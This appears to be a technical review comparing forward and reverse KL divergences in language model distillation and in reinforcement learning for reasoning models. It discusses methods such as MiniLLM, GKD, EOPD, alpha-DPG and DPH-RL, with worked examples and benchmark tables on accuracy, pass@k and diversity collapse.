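MiniLLM minimizes the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over complete responses. The student generates a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. Apart from a constant, the training signal for the token at position t is

R_t = Σ log( p(token) / π(token) ), summed from position t to the end of the response

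where p is the teacher and π the student, each conditioned on the text so far. This is the pseudo-reward for reverse KL, except that each token is credited only for the text from that point on. Training on it is a policy gradient method, as in reinforcement learning.

The plain version gave a noisy signal because a token's score depends on everything sampled after it. Gu and colleagues therefore computed each token's immediate effect exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and sampled only the later effects. The student also drifted toward short or even empty responses, because long ones accumulate more negative log ratios. Gu and colleagues corrected this by dividing the later part of the score by its length.

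Students, especially small ones, still sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high probability. To suppress it, Gu and colleagues sampled each token of the training text from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (20%) and the student's (80%). The argument for reverse KL assumes that text with high probability under the teacher is also good. Repetition is an exception, and reverse KL encourages the student to produce such exceptions.

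Gu and colleagues tested the method with students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters, training on about 12,500 human-written instructions and responses. GPT-4 rated each response and a reference answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the ratio of the two totals, as a percentage. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher:

| Training | Dolly | Self-Instruct | Vicuna |
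|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human responses | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| Teacher's token probabilities on human responses | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| The teacher itself | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

The gains were consistent across model sizes, and Gu and colleagues reported a negligible loss of diversity. But MiniLLM differs from the other methods both in using reverse KL and in training the student mostly on its own text, so the table cannot show which difference helped.

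### GKD: choosing the text and the divergence separately

Agarwal and colleagues made the two choices independent in Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). At each training step, with probability λ, the student generates responses to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset. The teacher and student then each compute a distribution over the next token at every position, and training reduces the average divergence between the two, using any divergence one chooses. The idea of training on the student's own responses comes from DAgger, with the teacher as the expert and the unfinished text as the state.

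Unlike MiniLLM, GKD does not send gradients through the sampling. Its training signal therefore leaves out how a token can raise later divergence by leading to text on which teacher and student disagree. This makes GKD's gradient less noisy, and GKD needs none of MiniLLM's fixes.

The experiments used T5 models, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 to 800 million parameters. Averaged over student sizes, training on student-generated text improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school math. For summarization, training this way on only 5% of the articles, with no human summaries, beat ordinary distillation on the full dataset.

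No divergence was best on every task. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL for their main results on summarization and math, and a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence close to forward KL for translation. For instruction tuning, where the student learns to follow many kinds of instructions, reverse KL did much better than forward KL.

The best choice of divergence also depended on how the student generated text at test time. Divergences closer to reverse KL gave better summaries when the student sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unmodified. The difference nearly disappeared when the student always took the most likely token. Some of reverse KL's advantage therefore comes from a sharper distribution, which a user could also get by lowering the temperature.

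### Four combinations

The direction of the divergence and the source of the text give four combinations, but papers often treat two of them as the only options.

| Source of the text | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher or fixed dataset | Classic distillation | Classic distillation with the divergence swapped |
| Student | GKD with forward KL | GKD with reverse KL, and most on-policy distillation since 2025 |

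A KL divergence between whole responses equals the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over the teacher's text for forward KL and the student's text for reverse KL. Applying forward KL at each token of student-generated text, or reverse KL at each token of teacher-generated text, gives a hybrid. The hybrid is still zero when the student matches the teacher at every position it trains on, but it is not a KL divergence between distributions over responses. Comparisons of "forward and reverse KL" on student-generated text therefore vary only the per-token divergence.

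*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) tests all four combinations while distilling Llama 3.2 from 3 billion to 1 billion parameters. The fixed text came from a dataset of instructions and responses, not from the teacher. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, averaged over five instruction-following benchmarks.

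| Source of the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Student | 23.5 | 27.1 |

Switching from forward to reverse KL gained almost 4 points, while changing the source of the training text gained about half a point. Robotics showed the opposite pattern, with most of the improvement coming from training on the states the learner visits. But the students here sampled at temperature 1, where Agarwal and colleagues found that the direction of the KL matters most. The gain from reverse KL on fixed text also varied between model families, from 3.8 points here to 1.7 for Qwen3 and 0.2 for OPT.

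Results on math are different. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Average accuracy over four math benchmarks was 28.8% for forward KL with an added SFT loss on teacher-generated text, 30.0% for forward KL on student-generated text, and 30.4% for reverse KL on student-generated text. The source of the text mattered somewhat more than the direction of the KL, though both differences are small, and two of the four benchmarks are competitions with only 30 problems each.

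### A teacher split between two continuations

Suppose a solution to a math problem could continue equally well with "Let" or "Suppose", and the teacher gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows the two divergences for students that increasingly favor "Let". The pull is the size of the gradient on the student's raw score for "Let", the number the model converts into a probability.

| Student's probability of "Let" | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward pull | Reverse pull |
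|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Both divergences are zero only at the even split, so reverse KL does not push this student toward either word. But if the student already gives one word 99.9% of the probability, forward KL pulls it back toward the even split about 70 times as strongly as reverse KL does. And if training relies on sampled tokens, as most recent methods do, the student generates the other word, "Suppose", only once in a thousand tries, so it rarely receives the correction. Reverse KL is mode-seeking here in the weak sense that it is slow to undo a loss of variety.

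In 2024, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues made much the same objection to the usual explanation of distillation results. They argued that reverse KL's mode-seeking and forward KL's averaging do not appear in language model distillation as people assume, because the textbook picture comes from fitting one bell curve to two peaks, and language models are not limited to a single bell curve.

The gradients that Luong and colleagues write out make the point precise. With q for the student's probability of a token and p for the teacher's, the gradient on the token's raw score is

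Forward KL: q − p

Reverse KL: q × ( log(q/p) − KL(π || p) )

Since a language model never gives a token exactly zero probability, the gradient of either forward or reverse KL is zero for every token only when the student matches the teacher. On this account, both directions eventually produce the same student but change it differently during training. Because few people train long enough to reach that point, Wu and colleagues proposed a loss called AKL, which adjusts the weights of the two directions during training.

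Luong and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute its relevance to real students. In a toy experiment with a student free to choose any probabilities, the two directions reached similar solutions after 300 epochs with 1,000 tokens. With 50,000 tokens, nearer the size of a real vocabulary, reverse KL was far ahead after the same number of epochs. They attribute this to the factor q in reverse KL's gradient, which lets training ignore the thousands of tokens to which the student already gives almost no probability. This supports the view that the two directions differ in speed. Luong and colleagues appeal to the student's limited capacity to argue that they also reach different solutions.

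Limited capacity can matter even without bell curves. A small student may fail to distinguish two contexts that the teacher treats differently, and then has to use one distribution for both. Suppose that the teacher gives A 89%, B 1% and C 10% in one context, swaps A and B in the other, and the two contexts are equally common. Forward KL is smallest for the arithmetic mean of the two distributions, which gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. Reverse KL is smallest for their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which gives A and B 33% each and C 35%. The forward-KL student therefore produces a token to which the teacher gives only 1% probability 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the reverse-KL student. This supports the argument for reverse KL, but the student achieves it by moving toward C, a safe choice that is never the teacher's most likely token, rather than by committing to a mode.

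AKL has not clearly beaten plain reverse KL. In the tests by Luong and colleagues, it scored lower on two of three model pairs and almost as high on the third (20.9 against 21.1). *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found AKL ahead on one pair, behind on another and level on the third.

### On-policy distillation since 2025

In 2025, combining reverse KL with student-generated text became a standard way to train small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Jin and colleagues credit two accounts in particular for this, one from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and one from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both reported that on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on math benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute used by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

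The method is simpler than MiniLLM. The reward for each token in the student's response is only that token's own log ratio, log p(token) − log π(token), and standard reinforcement learning code can then train the student. The teacher scores every token, while a correctness check gives one score for a whole response, which may run to thousands of tokens. Using only the sampled token instead of the full vocabulary also saves a lot of memory, but makes the signal noisier.

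*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 training steps raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, from 28.6% to 35.8%. Its 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 66.1%, so the student closed about a fifth of the gap. It did about the same on AIME 2025 and on another competition, AMC 2023. This is a useful gain for so little training, but the student remained far less accurate than its teacher.

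Jin and colleagues compared the method with reinforcement learning and classic distillation on a 4-billion-parameter student. They sampled eight answers to each problem in six math benchmarks and measured average accuracy and pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic distillation (forward KL, teacher's text) | 36.6% | 58.0% |
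| GRPO | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL, student's text) | 41.5% | 56.7% |

On-policy distillation did about as well as reinforcement learning on both measures. It was much more accurate on average than classic distillation but solved slightly fewer problems when given eight tries.

The method helps with some problems more than others. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 student on 904 problems that it mostly failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, covering both directions of KL, even as the student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. They suggest that once a student has made a mistake, the teacher's next-token probabilities guide it to continue the flawed solution rather than repair it. With the same code, a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2%.

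The size of the harm is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems, and the unmodified student scored from 40.0% to 46.7% when Yang and colleagues retested it. But none of their configurations showed any sign of improvement, so a lower divergence is poor evidence that a student has learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

### What the student loses

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that summaries became less varied as training moved from forward toward reverse KL. Luong and colleagues later found that the share of distinct two-word sequences in the students' outputs fell from 0.755 with forward KL to 0.600 with reverse KL. A second measure of diversity, which compares outputs with one another, hardly changed. The student's average confidence in its predictions rose from 0.75 to 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's.

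In math solutions, Jin and colleagues found that the teacher had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for a student trained with reverse KL on its own text. These high-entropy tokens are often points where a solution could go several ways.

Whether this narrows what the student can solve is less clear. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on its own text with three random seeds for each method, and sampled 64 answers to each test problem. These are averages over four math benchmarks:

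| Loss | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 42.0% | 71.8% |
| Reverse KL | 44.6% | 71.1% |

Training with reverse KL made the student's typical answer more accurate, while training with forward KL let it solve slightly more problems given many tries. That 0.7-point difference is small compared with the drop in entropy that Jin and colleagues measured, so much of the variety the student loses may be in wording rather than in ways of solving a problem.

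### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Jin and colleagues try to keep the accuracy of reverse KL and recover the variety. Their method, Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation (EOPD), uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL only where it should help, at the 15–20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. It computes the forward part over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, which saves memory and avoids the long tail of unlikely ones. If the entropy is in nats, the threshold oddly excludes the even split between "Let" and "Suppose", whose entropy is only 0.69, though it would include an even three-way split, at 1.10.

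EOPD raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy from 41.5% to 43.3% and its pass@8 from 56.7% to 61.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 1.0 points in accuracy and 2.4 in pass@8. Accuracy also seemed to depend on which tokens received the forward KL term. On four of the benchmarks, the smaller student averaged 31.7% with EOPD, 30.2% with forward KL added at every token and 29.4% with it added at a random fifth of tokens. But pass@8 was slightly higher with forward KL at every token than with EOPD (51.1% against 50.7%), so covering more of the teacher's distribution may account for most of the gain in pass@8.

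Others have had less success with EOPD.

| Test | Plain reverse KL | EOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, six math benchmarks | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| *Learning What to Imitate*, Qwen3 1.7B, four math benchmarks | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Xing and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, seven mixed benchmarks | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2 120M, instruction following | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Li and colleagues, TinyLLaMA 1.1B, instruction following | 24.0 | 21.2 |
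| Li and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B, instruction following | 28.4 | 26.3 |

The first three rows give average accuracy and the others give ROUGE-L. *Learning What to Imitate* closely followed Jin and colleagues' setup, with the same student, teacher and training problems, and found no benefit in pass@64 either (71.1% for both methods). EOPD probably helps under some conditions, but these tests don't show which.

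Xing and colleagues apply forward KL where the teacher and student disagree. For each token the student generates, they compute the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the ratio is at least 1, they use reverse KL. If it is lower, they use reverse KL with a probability equal to the ratio, and forward KL otherwise. They reason that the reverse-KL reward becomes extremely negative, and its gradient unreliable, for tokens the teacher would hardly ever produce. Across three math competitions, this method raised accuracy from 46.8% to 49.0%, and starting some solutions with text from the teacher raised it to 49.9%. Ignoring the tokens with extreme rewards alone gave 47.7%, so part of the gain came from removing bad gradients rather than from the mass-covering of forward KL.

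In the same experiment, training with forward KL alone, computed over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, reduced accuracy to 1.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute the drop to the truncated vocabulary. That explanation seems incomplete, since training with forward KL alone worked normally for Jin and colleagues and in *Learning What to Imitate*. Implementation details probably contributed too.

### Changing reverse KL from within

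Luong and colleagues keep reverse KL but remove a part of its gradient that they hold responsible for overconfidence. They split it into two terms, with q for the student's probability of the target token:

KL(π || p) = KL for target against non-target + (1 − q) × KL among the non-target tokens

The student can reduce the second term by matching the teacher on the other tokens or by raising q, which shrinks the factor in front. Suppose the teacher gives A 50%, B 49% and C 1%, while the student gives A 50% and B and C 25% each. The target is A, and the student already gives it the right probability. But the KL among the other tokens is 1.27 nats, which puts a gradient of −0.32 on A's raw score, so training pushes A above 50%. The push would stop once the student matched the teacher on B and C, but Luong and colleagues point out that a small student may never do so.

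Their loss, diversity-aware reverse KL, replaces the factor 1 − q with a constant (0.5 in the main experiments), so raising q no longer helps. Average ROUGE-L rose by 0.4 points for Qwen3 and Llama and by 2.0 for OPT. Rescaling the second term without removing its dependence on q did not produce the gain. Diversity recovered modestly, with the share of distinct two-word sequences rising from 0.60 to 0.62, about a seventh of the way back to the forward-KL student's share.

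Li and colleagues split reverse KL differently, into a term that rewards tokens the teacher considers likely and a term that rewards entropy in the student. Ordinary reverse KL weights them equally. With weight λ on the teacher's term and 1 − λ on the entropy, the best student distribution at a given position is proportional to

p(token)^(λ / (1 − λ))

This is the teacher's distribution at a different temperature. At λ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the target is the teacher itself. A larger λ makes the target sharper than the teacher, and a smaller one makes it flatter. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Distillation, sets λ separately for each token:

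λ = 1 − (teacher's entropy) / log(vocabulary size)

As written, the formula makes the target sharper than the teacher at nearly every position, although they describe the method as a way to imitate the teacher closely where it is confident and preserve uncertainty where it is not. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, λ falls to 0.5 only when the teacher is as uncertain as an even split over 224 tokens. An even split between "Let" and "Suppose" stays even, but a 60–40 split gives an exponent of about 15 and a target of 99.8% for the likelier word. If the code uses this formula, the method is much more mode-seeking than ordinary reverse KL.

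It still raised average ROUGE-L from 18.1 to 21.6 for GPT-2, from 24.0 to 25.7 for TinyLLaMA and from 28.4 to 29.6 for Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that sharper targets may be cleaner. Their math results are harder to interpret. Their 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 47.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark, up from 14.6% with plain reverse KL, but Jin and colleagues reached 50.1% with plain reverse KL and a student of the same size, so Li and colleagues' baseline was probably weak.

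*Learning What to Imitate* changes the target rather than the divergence. At each token it builds a geometric mixture of the student's and the teacher's distributions, which favors tokens to which both assign high probability. The mixture stays close to the student where the student is confident and moves toward the teacher where the student is uncertain. Training minimizes forward KL to this mixture. The method averaged 44.8% accuracy and 72.8% pass@64 on the four math benchmarks, against 44.6% and 71.1% for plain reverse KL. During training the student's entropy fell almost as low as with reverse KL, even though the loss was forward KL.

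## Reinforcement learning: the case for mass-covering divergences against diversity collapse

Distillation with reverse KL makes a student's text less varied, but the student seems to lose the ability to solve only a few problems. Reinforcement learning often makes a model lose the ability to solve more. Researchers call this loss diversity collapse, and it is the main evidence for replacing reverse KL with a divergence closer to forward KL.

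### Better first answers, fewer solved problems

Researchers first noticed the problem in RLHF, where Robert Kirk and colleagues, among others, reported from 2023 on that trained models give less varied outputs. RLVR then made the effects easier to measure, because an automatic check can count how many problems a model solves given many attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues used such counts to compare reasoning models with their base models. Kruszewski and colleagues summarize this and similar work as showing that, given enough attempts, base models already find the solutions RLVR seemed to teach, and that the trained models often gain less from extra attempts.

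The usual measure is pass@k, which can fall even as accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Another model that always solves the first problem and never the second also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its score stays there however many attempts it gets. Training can make a model more like the second one and still raise its pass@1, if the model learns to solve more problems reliably than it stops solving.

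Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs can be checked automatically. GRPO raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 55.3% to 70.0%, but lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%. The base model overtook the trained one at about 16 attempts. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, but the trained model failed in all 256 attempts on others that the base model had occasionally solved. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

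Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found the same with Llama 3.1 8B on Bird, a benchmark where the model answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 42.4% to 58.5% but lowered pass@16 from 75.0% to 67.7%. After training with standard methods, the model solved about 85% of the problems it could solve before.

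Diversity does not always collapse, though. In the same study, GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven math benchmarks from 22.3% to 41.4%, and average pass@k from 65.4% to 67.7%. Pass@k fell only on the two sets of AIME problems. When a model starts out answering badly, the gains from training may outweigh the loss of variety.

### Why reverse KL gets the blame

Maximizing a reward with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted target. Suppose a base model finds a correct proof A 9% of the time, a different correct proof B 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the tilted target approaches 90% A and 10% B, so it still includes both proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity must come from the way training approximates the target. They attribute it to reverse KL, which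 penalizes dropping B only slightly.

A policy that always gives A has a reverse KL of log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, from this target. The training objective multiplies that by β, so dropping B lowers the objective by about 0.01 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.0001 units at β = 0.001, while every wrong answer loses a full unit. Training also pushes the policy toward A, because it samples A nine times as often as B and so at first reinforces it nine times as often. A penalty of 0.0001 units can hardly hold back that drift when the gradients are noisy.

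Many recent methods set β to zero. Any mixture of A and B then earns the same reward, so the objective does not stop the policy from dropping B. A forward KL penalty would grow to infinity as the policy's probability of B fell to zero.

This is a good explanation of how variety gets lost, but it doesn't separate the direction of the KL penalty from its weight, β. When β is zero, there is no KL penalty in either direction, so any collapse shows the effect of maximizing reward alone. If a reverse-KL penalty preserves variety when β is large, the weight may matter more than the direction. Some researchers also reply that the target distribution has often already collapsed, so fitting it perfectly would not help.

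Li and colleagues go further and argue that a reverse-KL penalty for moving away from the reference model speeds up the loss of old skills. If so, a model trained with the penalty should retain fewer of those skills than one trained without it.

### Filtering the base model

In distribution matching, the researcher writes down the target first and then chooses a divergence for fitting it. For problems with an automatic check v(y), equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Kruszewski and colleagues choose

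p(y) = base(y) v(y) / Z

where Z is the probability that the base model answers correctly. The formula deletes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Among all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, this one has the smallest KL(p || base), which equals log(1/Z). In the example with proofs A and B, Z is 10%, the filtered target is 90% A and 10% B, and its distance from the base model is 2.3 nats.

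Sampling directly from this target would require generating answers with the base model and discarding the wrong ones, which is wasteful on hard problems. Scoring an answer is easier because it takes only the base model's probability, the check and an estimate of Z. In 2021, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues used such scores to control generated text. Their algorithm, now called KL-DPG, trains the policy on the forward-KL pseudo-reward. Go and colleagues extended it to every f-divergence as f-DPG, which gives each answer the pseudo-reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)), where f′ is the derivative of the generator.

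Kruszewski and colleagues put the α-divergences into f-DPG and called the result α-DPG. Its pseudo-reward is

R(y) = ( (p(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

with forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. In practice they drop the division by 1 − α and cap the rest at 10, because a rare answer can otherwise receive an enormous weight. They also subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other answers to the same problem. The table shows what the policy's answers earn before that subtraction.

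| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 16 times too rare | 10 (15 without the cap) | 7 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Correct, 4 times too common | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At low α, training strongly favors correct answers that the policy produces too rarely, and even lowers the probability of correct answers that it produces too often. At α = 0.999, every correct answer earns about 0 and every wrong one earns −1, so training barely distinguishes between correct answers. This is the ordinary RLVR reward shifted down by one.

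Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that makes the trade-off exact. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let π_c be the policy restricted to its correct answers. For any α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = (1 − a^α) / (α(1 − α)) + a^α D_α(π_c, p)

The first term depends only on accuracy, and the second measures how well the policy's correct answers match the target's mix. At α = 0.999, the first term is about 10 for a policy that errs 1% of the time, while the second is only about 0.1 for a policy that never gives proof B. Variety therefore matters little near reverse KL, except in choosing between equally accurate policies. At α = 0.25, the corresponding values are 0.013 and 0.41.

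### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on the Lean prover, using about 10,000 solvable problems for training and 200 for testing. Each training run lasted 200 steps, with 512 proofs generated per step. α-DPG needed no more compute than GRPO because it estimated Z from the four proofs already generated for each problem during training. Using 128 proofs from the base model for the estimate did not clearly help.

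The last column of the table measures how varied the lemmas in a model's proofs were, as an entropy in nats.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
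| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

As the theory predicts, the prover gets more accurate and its proofs get less varied as α rises. Coverage was best at α = 0.25. At α = 0.999, the model was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO and lost the same amount of coverage. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the choice of divergence can control the tradeoff between variety and accuracy in a reasoning model.

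These results are weaker evidence against reverse-KL penalties. The GRPO run that collapsed had no penalty. Adding a strong one raised pass@256 from 81.0% to 87.0%, slightly above the base model, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues' claim predicts. The best α-DPG model solved only three more of the 200 test problems than the penalized GRPO model, and its pass@1 was 1.3 points higher. Chance could easily account for three problems, since coverage also dropped by nine problems when α went from 0.96 to 0.97. So a pull toward the base model restored most of the lost coverage with either direction of KL.

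The intermediate settings are more attractive. With α = 0.9, the model kept almost all of the base model's coverage and achieved most of GRPO's gain in accuracy. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this version of GRPO only with β at 0 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether intermediate penalties would do as well. Another of their baselines, which adds extra reward to GRPO for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability, performed as well as α = 0.9, with 67.7% pass@1 and 86.0% pass@256.

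These models were also far from their targets. With β = 0.1, the tilted target gives a correct answer 99.6% of the time even on a problem that the base model solves only 1% of the time, and the filtered target of α-DPG is always correct. Yet the penalized GRPO model and the α = 0.25 model both had a pass@1 of little more than 60%. Part of that gap must come from testing on new problems, but GRPO without a penalty reached 70% on the same ones. The comparison therefore seems to reflect how quickly each method moves the model toward its target, and in what order the model learns things, more than what model the method would eventually produce.

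Kruszewski and colleagues leave this question open. A divergence can change both the path of training and the best policy that a limited model can reach. They suggest raising α gradually during training to separate these effects. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, that would indicate that the path matters. They also note that their evidence comes from a single base model and task, and that α-DPG is unstable at α of 0.5 or less without the cap.

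### Rehearsing what the model already knows

Li and colleagues keep the reward and change the penalty instead of choosing a new target. Their method, DPH-RL, treats a prompt differently depending on whether the model has already mastered it. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. For Llama, a prompt enters the mastered set if at least six answers are correct, and stays there only if one further answer is also correct. In the SQL experiments, this gave 2,248 mastered prompts and 6,710 unmastered ones.

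On unmastered prompts, DPH-RL trains the model on the reward alone, with no divergence penalty. On mastered prompts, it drops the reward and penalizes only divergence from the base model, which it estimates from stored answers. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers while it trains on harder problems. Li and colleagues describe this as a form of experience replay, an older technique in which a model keeps training on stored examples so that it doesn't forget them. The method also saves compute because the reference model does not have to run during training.

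They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SQL benchmark Bird, then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and on math. In the table, DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger updates. The math column shows average pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training on SQL | Bird, most likely answer | Bird pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
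| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Forward and reverse KL tie on Bird, the training dataset, but forward KL is 5 points ahead on Spider and more than 12 points ahead on math, where it preserves the base model's ability almost perfectly. This looks more like forward KL reducing forgetting than preserving diversity on the training task.

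The reverse-KL run used DAPO's settings, so DAPO is the fairest baseline for measuring the penalty's effect. With the penalty, coverage rose by about 3 points on Bird and 4 on Spider, and fell by about 4 on math. The claim that a reverse-KL penalty is worse than none therefore holds only for math. When Li and colleagues trained on math instead, the claim held for Llama, whose average pass@k was 49.6% with the penalty and 51.8% with plain GRPO. It did not hold for Qwen, which scored 68.0% with the penalty and 67.7% with plain GRPO. It is unclear why a penalty for leaving the reference should make a model forget more, and Li and colleagues offer no mechanism beyond reverse KL's general tendency to seek modes.

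However, the main comparison changes more than the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse-KL penalty covered every prompt and every answer the model generated, including wrong ones, and it competed with the reward on all of them. The forward-KL term covered only correct answers to mastered prompts, and those prompts no longer received any reward training. DPH-RL's advantage might come from splitting the prompts, keeping only correct answers or rehearsing them, and some of it would perhaps remain with a different divergence.

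A less prominent set of runs by Li and colleagues gives better evidence. These runs used several α-divergences, with the same prompt split and penalty weight. Their α scale is the reverse of the one in α-DPG, so forward KL is at α = 1 here.

| Divergence on mastered prompts | Bird pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, nearer reverse KL | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
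| α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

Coverage on both SQL benchmarks rises steadily as the divergence moves toward forward KL, so the direction seems to have some effect. On math, though, even the divergence closest to reverse KL scored 57.90, compared with 48.45 for the ordinary reverse-KL penalty. Most of the 12-point gap on math therefore probably comes from the other parts of DPH-RL.

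The strength of the penalty matters about as much as its direction. Raising the weight on the Jensen–Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider. The amount of rehearsal matters even more. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all 8,958 prompts, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, the highest of any trained model, but the accuracy of the most likely answer fell to 57.4%, slightly below plain GRPO. Rehearsing only the 692 prompts that the base model had answered correctly in all eight attempts still gave a pass@16 of 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider.

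To test variety directly, Li and colleagues also built a base model that answered SQL questions in five recognizable styles, then trained copies of it and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers came in a single style, as expected from a mode-seeking penalty, while the forward-KL model kept using several. Variety in style doesn't show whether the model could solve more problems, however, and on Bird, where coverage was measured, forward and reverse KL tied.

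### Matching rewards within a group

Forward KL is easy to estimate in DPH-RL because the stored answers come from the reference model. It is harder to use when the target depends on a graded reward, since nobody can draw samples from such a target directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, try to avoid the problem by matching the target only within the small group of responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. Their method is called DMPO. For a group of eight responses with rewards r_i, the target shares are

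p_i = exp(r_i / T) / Σ exp(r_j / T)

where the temperature T is 1/15 in the main experiments. The policy's shares are

q_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ exp(ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i is the average log-probability per token of response i. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between p_i and q_i to GRPO's loss.

Each test problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, has many valid solutions of unequal quality. The main score compares each solution with that of a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO raised it from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems in images. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. With 16 attempts at each image problem, DMPO reached 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%, although both found a valid solution almost every time. DMPO's extra attempts therefore seem to find better solutions instead of repeating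 the same mediocre one. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so the results do not compare DMPO with a reverse-KL penalty.

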